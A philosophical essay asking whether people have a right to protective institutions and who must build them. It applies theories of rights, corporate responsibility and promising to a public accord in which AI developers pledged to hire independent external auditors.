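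Collins takes the objection more seriously than most defenders of economic rights do. She sets three conditions for a human right to a good such as food. First, one or more agents must owe the good to each person, and they wrong her if she lacks it. Second, they must owe it regardless of which institutions exist. Third, she or her representative must be allowed to use threats or coercion to get it. No agent can supply food to everyone who needs it, and without institutions nothing assigns each hungry person to a particular supplier. Collins concludes that no human right to food meets all three conditions. She adds that claims to protection from violence face the same problem, although the right not to be attacked does not.

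One possible answer is that humanity as a whole owes the protection. The philosopher Bill Wringe holds a view of this kind. Collins illustrates it with two people who can save a drowning toddler only if they work together. Wringe explains each person's duty to start cooperating by a duty that they share as a pair. Collins thinks the good chance of saving the child explains it just as well. She also objects that humanity has no way of making decisions, and that blaming all of humanity would also blame people who did more than their share.

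Her own solution is to change what people are owed. Every person has a claim on every agent to fair consideration, followed by action. The agent must form a reasonable belief about which measure, if any, to take to help people get the good, without treating any claimant unfairly, and must then take that measure. Collins gives four rules for choosing it:

- The agent must reasonably believe that the measure will help.
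- The agent must reasonably believe that taking it isn't wrong.
- No other available measure may have a higher expected value.
- If several measures tie, or the agent can't compare them, the agent must choose at random.

The last rule removes the agent's discretion, though it may look odd. If teaching adults to read and paying for children's medicine rank equally, the agent must in effect pick one at random and do it. This turns a vague duty to consider helping into a perfect duty to do one particular thing.

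Collins says that the measure will very often be a step towards coordinating with others to reform powerful collective bodies. Her account can therefore lead to the argument's conclusion without a right to the good itself. But an agent who reasons carefully and finds nothing worth doing has fulfilled the duty. If everyone reasonably did so, perhaps because each expected too little help from the others, the institution would not exist and nobody would have wronged the people who needed it. The duty is also hard to enforce, since outsiders can rarely tell how carefully someone deliberated. Collins leaves open how much coercion would be proportionate, and mentions public disapproval as a possible form.

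Kahn prefers to treat human rights as priorities of justice rather than claim-rights. In her view, they are important enough to give everyone weighty duties to work together on institutions that guarantee them. Everyone's rights taken together justify each person's duty, so the duty isn't owed to any particular right-holder. This fits the argument well, but Kahn accepts that it makes human rights partly a matter of shared goals and so changes what many philosophers mean by a right.

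None of these replies fully answers O'Neill. Before an institution exists, a person without protection usually can't name anyone who wrongs her by failing to protect her. But she may still have smaller claims, such as to fair consideration or a serious government plan, and other people still have reason to act. The argument therefore supports a goal and probably an imperfect duty to pursue it. That duty becomes perfect only if something determines who has to build what. Whether the party with that duty could ever be a company is a separate question.

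### What changes if the result is only a goal?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick distinguished between treating rights as constraints, which limit what each person may do, and treating them as goals, which means trying to reduce total rights violations. He imagined a mob that will kill and burn its way through part of a town unless someone punishes a man for a crime he did not commit. Punishing the man would violate his rights but prevent many other violations. Someone who treated rights only as goals would punish him, but Nozick thought this was plainly wrong because each person's rights limit what others may do to them, even for a good end.

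Nozick therefore rejects the argument's missing premise. One person's right to security forbids others to attack her, but it doesn't require them to create a police force. He still expected something like a police force to emerge. People without a state would pay firms to protect them, one firm would come to dominate each area, and it would gradually become a minimal state, though nobody would have had a duty to found it. Once the dominant firm stopped outsiders from enforcing their rights by risky methods, it would have to compensate them, normally by protecting them as well. So Nozick does arrive at a duty to provide protection, but the firm has that duty because it restricted the outsiders.

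Sen thought that constraints alone were too rigid. *Rights and Agency* (1982) describes a gang that plans to beat up a shopkeeper called Ali. His friend Donna can find out where to reach him with a warning only by breaking into another man's room, which a strict constraint forbids. Sen proposed "goal rights", which count the fulfilment of rights among the things that make an outcome good, so a serious beating can outweigh a minor trespass. Such goals can include institutions. In "Property and Hunger" (1988), Sen described the right not to be hungry as primarily a moral claim about what to value and "what institutional structure we should aim for".

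The two ideas can work together. A government can pursue the goal of effective courts while accepting that it must not jail innocent people to make the courts look effective. Most people probably hold some mix of the two.

Unlike a constraint, a goal can be partly achieved. A government that halves its country's murder rate has come closer to the goal of making people secure, but a police officer who tortures half as many suspects as before is still violating people's rights.

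Goals also have to be weighed against one another. A city that can afford either 50 police officers or 50 nurses may reasonably choose the nurses, even though people have a right to security. It would need a much stronger justification for sending its existing officers to beat people.

Delay is the most troubling difference. If a government opens a court in 2032 instead of 2030, people who needed it in the meantime are worse off. But if the court was only a goal, the government did not owe it to any of them. It could also postpone the court again in 2032, since one more year usually does little additional harm. Twenty one-year delays could each seem reasonable and together leave people without a court for twenty years.

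### Making a goal binding

International law has a partial solution to this problem. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, covers rights such as health, food and education. Poor states can't provide all of these at once. Article 2 therefore requires each state to use the maximum of its available resources to take steps towards "achieving progressively the full realization" of the rights, though a state could read this as permission to wait.

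The UN committee that monitors the treaty rejected that reading in its General Comment 3 of 1990. A state may take time to realise the rights fully, but it must begin within a reasonably short time after the treaty takes effect for it. Its steps must be "deliberate, concrete and targeted", and it must move "as expeditiously and effectively as possible". A state that deliberately reduces its fulfilment of the rights must justify this with particular care. Some duties apply immediately, including the duty not to discriminate.

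The committee also set a minimum. It presumes that a state is failing in its obligations if a significant number of people there lack essential food, basic health care, shelter or the most basic education. The state can rebut this by showing that it made every effort to use the resources it had. Even a state that is very short of money must monitor how far people lack these things and make plans to provide them.

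The treaty is even stricter about primary education. Under Article 14, a state that has not made primary education compulsory and free when it joins has two years to adopt a detailed plan for doing so, and the plan must set a reasonable deadline. The state may take several years to build its schools, but anyone can check after two years whether it has a plan.

Kahn objects that progressive realisation creates two classes of people if we treat it as an account of the rights themselves. Someone in a rich country would have a right to health care, while someone in a poor country would have a right only to efforts to improve it. She accepts it as an account of what a government must do when it can't yet guarantee the right, which seems the better way to understand it. Everyone then has the same right, and the steps a government owes depend on its means.

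South Africa's constitution uses similar language about housing, and the country's Constitutional Court applied it in 2000. Irene Grootboom and about 900 other people, most of them children, were living on a sports field after the authorities evicted them from private land. The court ruled that the government's housing programme was unreasonable because it included no relief for people in desperate need, and that the state had to devise one that did. It did not order the state to give each family a house, and Grootboom still had no permanent house when she died in 2008. The ruling gave the residents something close to Sen's metaright, a claim to a serious policy.

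## Who owes the duty to build, and does a public promise change it?

The residents in the Grootboom case brought their housing claim against the South African state, and it would have been odd to demand a housing policy from a construction company. States are the obvious builders of institutions because, unlike companies, they can raise taxes to fund them, pass laws to make people obey them, and have governments that voters can remove if they fail.

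The United Nations has tried to define companies' human rights duties. One of its expert bodies drafted rules that would have given companies the same range of duties as states accept by treaty. Business groups and human rights campaigners fought over the draft, few governments backed it, and the UN's Commission on Human Rights declined to act on it. The political scientist John Ruggie took over the subject in 2005. In his *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), states remain the "primary duty-bearers" and must take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuses by companies. Companies have a separate responsibility to respect human rights, even where the state neglects its own duty.

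The Principles cover every company but do not mention AI, so applying them to the Accord requires inference. They suggest that the American government can use a voluntary accord as one measure among several, but cannot transfer its duty to protect people to the six companies that signed.

### Why put any of the duty on companies?

A company might share the duty because it causes a risk, because it can reduce the risk, or because it profits from it.

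The strongest ground for a duty to build safety institutions is having caused the risk. A developer that trains a model able to break into computers exposes other people to a danger they did not choose, and a duty not to harm them plausibly includes a duty to take precautions. In 2009 the business ethicist Nien-hê Hsieh argued from the duty not to cause harm that multinationals should promote well-ordered institutions in countries that lack them, so his argument doesn't require companies to be charitable. One objection is that unelected companies would be interfering in politics. This is a serious worry if an AI developer helps design the regulator that will supervise it, but much less so if it only hires an auditor for itself.

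Being able to reduce a risk can create a duty to influence other people's conduct. Ruggie uses the word "leverage" for a company's ability to change the wrongful practices of another party that causes harm. A company that contributes to the harm should use its leverage, and if it has too little, it may be able to gain more by working with others. But if ability alone were enough to create a duty, too many parties would have one. For example, a large bank could pay for audits of every frontier developer, but hardly anyone thinks it has a duty to do so.

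Profit seems relevant to who owes the duty, because it is fair for those who gain from a risky activity to pay for the precautions. But some people who profit, such as a pensioner whose fund holds Alphabet shares, can't inspect a model. Profit has only a small role in the Principles, where Ruggie notes that a company may look complicit if it benefits from another party's abuse.

Most of the Accord's signatories have all three connections to the risk. Nvidia is a harder case because it mainly sells chips. It profits from other companies' models and could refuse to supply careless customers, but it does not train most of the models people worry about. It therefore has more reason to attach safety conditions to its sales than to audit its own models, though it promised the audit.

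### What the UN Principles ask of companies

Ruggie asks companies to publish a commitment to respect human rights, approved at the most senior level. He also asks them to carry out due diligence, which means finding out how their work might harm people's rights, acting on the findings, checking whether the action worked and reporting on it. Finally, he asks them to give people a way to complain and obtain a remedy for harm the company caused or contributed to.

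These duties largely require building institutions. Due diligence has to continue for as long as the risks do, so someone at the right level needs to be responsible for it, with a budget and oversight. A complaints procedure needs staff, a timetable people know in advance, and protection from interference by the company. A company that has never harmed anyone could still fall short if it has nobody to hear complaints.

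The Accord's internal team and board committee roughly match what Ruggie asks for inside a company, but its provisions for outsiders are much weaker. Under the Principles, a company whose work carries severe risks should report formally on how it deals with them, while an Accord signatory can keep its auditor's findings private. Industry schemes based on human rights standards should also let affected people raise concerns when members break their commitments, and the Accord has no such procedure. A signatory could not easily dismiss these standards by saying that the Accord is about safety and not human rights, because the danger is to people's lives.

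Under the Principles, people could properly complain about a missing auditor. Ruggie defines a grievance as a perceived injustice that evokes a sense of entitlement, which may be based on "explicit or implicit promises", among other things.

### Too weak or too broad?

When the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Principles in June 2011, Human Rights Watch objected that the Council had created no way to check whether companies followed them. Nine years later, the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark, which scores large companies on their published policies and practices, found that nearly half of those it assessed scored zero on due diligence. The legal scholar David Bilchitz thought the framework behind the Principles focused mostly on companies avoiding harm, when they should also help to realise people's rights.

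Other critics think the Principles go too far because they cover companies of every size and virtually every internationally recognised right. In theory, a small software firm must consider everything from torture to the right to rest. Hsieh argued in 2015 that human rights obligations should stay with states and that companies should have none, although he had earlier argued that companies should promote just institutions.

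The complaint about weakness seems more serious for frontier developers. They are few, rich and well staffed, so the concern about burdening small firms doesn't apply to them. Legislators can also add enforcement without abandoning Ruggie's approach. In 2017, France passed a law requiring its largest companies to publish and carry out a plan for preventing serious abuses, and people with a legal interest can ask a court to order a company to comply.

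### Can a company owe anything?

Ruggie assumes that companies can have responsibilities, but some philosophers deny that a company can have moral duties of its own. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that it can. They hold that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand the choice and get evidence about it, and has control over what it does.

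They also argue that a group's judgments can differ from those of its members. Suppose three directors vote on whether to delay a model:

| | Is there a serious gap in our controls? | Would a serious gap require a delay? | Should we delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for a delay, and a majority rejects the delay. To act coherently, the board has to overrule one of these majorities. If it follows the votes on the reasons, it will delay the model even though two of its three directors oppose the delay. That decision belongs to the board, and a count of the directors' opinions on the delay can't explain it.

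List and Pettit would hold a company responsible as well as its members. They worry that if only individuals can be blamed, people can organise a company so that it does great harm while nobody in it has done anything very bad. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but a later manslaughter prosecution collapsed because the evidence did not show that any sufficiently senior person was guilty.

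The philosopher Manuel Velasquez objects that people originate everything a company does, so the moral responsibility is theirs. In his view, talk of what the company "intended" is a figure of speech. He also points out that punishing a company hurts shareholders and employees who did nothing wrong.

Velasquez is right that the wrong people can be punished, but his view does not explain promises well. Sundar Pichai signed the Accord for Google. If only people can promise, the duty to hire an auditor is his, and if he resigned, he would take it with him even though he could no longer hire anyone for Google. His successor might inherit the duty with the job, but then it seems to belong to the company. Customers act as though a company's promises still hold after a change of chief executive.

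### Why promises bind

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon explains the duty to keep a promise by the assurance the promise gives. Roughly, if one person deliberately leads another to expect that he will do something, knows that she wants to be assured of it, and aims to assure her, then he must do it unless she releases him or he has a special justification. This holds only if both of them understand what is going on.

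A promise can be binding even if the other person doesn't act on it. Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche Spring 2023* (2023), a set of teaching notes, recounts Scanlon's example of a man with an embarrassing secret who asks someone to promise not to tell it. He would have done nothing differently without the promise, but he wanted the assurance. According to the notes, a promise requires performance, whereas for someone who has only raised an expectation, warning that he won't fulfil it is sometimes enough.

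Other philosophers think that a promise creates a duty directly, because people have the power to bind themselves by saying so. David Hume mocked this idea by comparing it to transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that a priest's words turn bread into the body of Christ. Its modern defenders answer that people have this power because it is valuable to have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), Joseph Raz thinks it is valuable because it gives people more control over their lives and lets them make commitments that enable cooperation. He allows that institutions can have such powers too, but thinks the value of those powers needs a somewhat different explanation.

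David Owens thinks promises are valuable because they give the person promised authority over the person who promises. If you promise me a lift home, I gain the right to require you to drive me, and Owens thinks people often want that right for its own sake, apart from wanting to know what will happen.

The two approaches disagree about a promise that nobody believes. For Owens, a notorious liar who promises someone a lift still gives that person authority over him and still has to drive. Scanlon's principle requires the liar to have good reason to think he has given assurance, and he may have no such reason. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace raised a related problem in 2003. A promise often assures us because we think it binds the person who made it, but on Scanlon's account it binds him only once it has assured us.

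### Who holds a promise made to the public?

None of these philosophers was writing about AI companies, so what their theories imply for the auditor pledge is again an inference.

Scanlon's theory fits the aim of the pledge well, because the signatories were explicitly trying to give people assurance they want. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, they declared that the four layers of controls and audits would give customers and the public confidence that the technology operates as intended. But many people don't trust the companies. On Scanlon's account, a developer with a terrible reputation might owe the public less than a trusted competitor that signed the same pledge, which seems backwards. The power theories avoid this problem because they don't depend on whether anyone believed the promise.

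Owens's theory has difficulty explaining who holds the authority to insist on or waive a promise made to the public. Someone who is promised a lift can decide whether to insist on it, but millions of people can't each decide whether Meta must have an auditor, because some would insist and others would release Meta from its promise. They could hold the authority together, but they would need a body to exercise it for them.

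It is also unclear whether anyone accepted the promise. Thomas Hobbes described the transfer of a right as going to a person "that accepteth it", and if I offer to repaint your house and you refuse, I have no duty to turn up with a brush. The possible recipients of the auditor pledge are in quite different positions:

| Possible promisee | Did it accept? | Who could release a company? |
|---|---|---|
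| The US government | Yes, on the natural reading of Trump's signature | The president, or a successor |
| The other five signatories | Probably, since they signed the same document | Those five companies |
| Customers | Perhaps, if they bought a model because of the pledge | Each customer, but only for itself |
| The public | It had no way to accept or refuse | Nobody, unless a government can act for it |

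A promise to the government is the easiest to identify and cancel. The president could release all six companies in a social media post. The White House may already have granted a small release in December, when, according to CNA, it reported that the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet. If the companies owe the promise to the public, it is more secure, but nobody has clear authority to insist on it. The signatories also wrote of building a positive future for "the American people and the world", and an American president can't waive a promise on behalf of people in other countries.

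When people haven't accepted a promise, one option is to presume their acceptance if the promise benefits them and places no burden on them. Senator Warren's criticism of self-regulation doesn't defeat this presumption, because she objected to relying on promises, not to companies having auditors.

Some theories explain why breaking the pledge is wrong without identifying a promisee. Liberman (2020) describes the view that a promise-breaker unfairly takes advantage of a valuable social practice that other people maintain. A developer that wins goodwill by pledging to hire an auditor and then hires nobody does this, and it makes the next developer's pledge harder to believe. But on this view the developer wrongs everyone who keeps promises, so the people who were waiting for this promise to be kept have no special complaint.

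### From an imperfect duty to a date

Before the Accord, a developer might have had an imperfect duty to help create institutions that protect people from its models. It could have met that duty by paying for research, expanding its own safety team or supporting a public inspectorate. Nobody could say it had wronged them by choosing one over another.

A promise can settle who must do what, and by when, without waiting for a legislature. In *The Inadequacy of our Traditional Conception of the Duties*, Ashford gives institutions the role of specifying and allocating duties. A company that makes a promise does a little of this itself. The September text commits each signatory to work with an independent external auditor, and the December statement adds the date, 1 January. By then, a signatory can no longer answer that it is helping in some other way.

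The auditor pledge doesn't specify how thorough the audit must be or to whom the company owes it. A perfect duty would specify both, so the pledge only partly meets the standard for one.

The promise also seems to create a new duty beside the old one, and the two duties may be owed to different people. If I have a general duty to help the poor and promise £100 to a particular charity, the charity can now complain if I don't pay, but the poor have no new claim on me. Similarly, a nurse in a hospital that a model might attack may never have heard of the Accord. If a developer carelessly endangers her, it wrongs her regardless of what it promised Trump.

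For the same reason, keeping the promise doesn't fulfill the original duty. Ruggie similarly argues that a company's voluntary good works do not offset a failure to respect rights elsewhere in its operations. A developer chooses what to promise and will tend to choose something it can manage. All six signatories could hire an auditor on time and still do much less than they should to protect people. Companies that signed nothing keep whatever duties they had before.

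### "Morally binding"

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes Trump calling the Accord "morally binding." He does not explain why in the quoted remarks, so the claim has to be judged by what the companies did.

Trump can't impose a moral duty on Google by announcing that it has one. Google would have the duty on Scanlon's account because it deliberately gave people an assurance they wanted, and on Raz's or Owens's because it communicated an intention to bind itself. The signatories' statement that each company is "committed to doing this" is good evidence that Google did both. Trump's description is weaker evidence, but it matters a little because a company that thought it had only expressed a hope had a good reason to correct him.

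So the description is probably true of the September promise, but less clearly true of the 31 December date, because the companies may have promised only to try to meet it.

The phrase "morally binding" can also mislead because it sounds like a substitute for "legally binding", and Trump used it while opposing federal legislation. A moral duty to hire an auditor is no reason to oppose a law requiring one, just as the moral duty to repay debts is no reason to abolish debt collection. Trump also told reporters that it is very hard for outsiders to get into these models because they are so complex, yet the agreement's third promise is to let an outsider do roughly that.

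### If rivals break the promise, or circumstances change

Suppose a signatory has no auditor on 1 January and points out that two of its competitors have none either. Hobbes would have had some sympathy, because no power can compel the signatories to keep the Accord. He thought that when two parties trust each other to perform later without such a power over them, any reasonable suspicion voids their agreement, since whoever performs first puts himself at the other's mercy.

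Hobbes, however, said the suspicion has to come from something that happened after the agreement, because a fact that did not stop someone from promising can't excuse him from performing. The six companies knew on 29 September that they were competitors and that the Accord had no penalties, so they would need something new to excuse them, such as a rival's announcement that it had decided not to hire anybody.

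A rival's breach would help excuse a company only if each company had promised on condition that the others performed. Duball reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said developers are "moving together as one", which slightly supports that reading. But the Accord makes every company responsible for its own technology, and the signatories committed themselves whether or not anyone requires the audits. A rival's breach might cancel what a company owes to that rival, but not what it owes to customers and the public, who have broken no promise.

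Whether competitors' conduct excuses a broken promise also depends on how much the developer would lose by keeping it. When Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, it could argue that stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace. Hiring an auditor, by contrast, costs a frontier developer little, whatever its competitors do. Their conduct becomes a better excuse if the auditor finds a serious problem and the company must decide whether to delay a model while others keep releasing theirs.

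Changed circumstances can justify missing the promised date if the change is serious and the company could not have planned for it. If hackers break into the chosen auditor's systems on 30 December, the company is right to withhold access to its unreleased models the next day. It has a much weaker excuse if good auditors turn out to be expensive or busy, because everyone knew there were few of them. It has no excuse if it decides that audits no longer suit its strategy, since a promise is meant to bind the person who made it even when they would rather do something else.

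A company with a good excuse for missing the 31 December deadline would still have a duty to hire an auditor as soon as it properly could, and to explain the delay in the meantime. It should publish that explanation, because nobody has settled whether the company owes it to the president, its competitors, its customers or the public.
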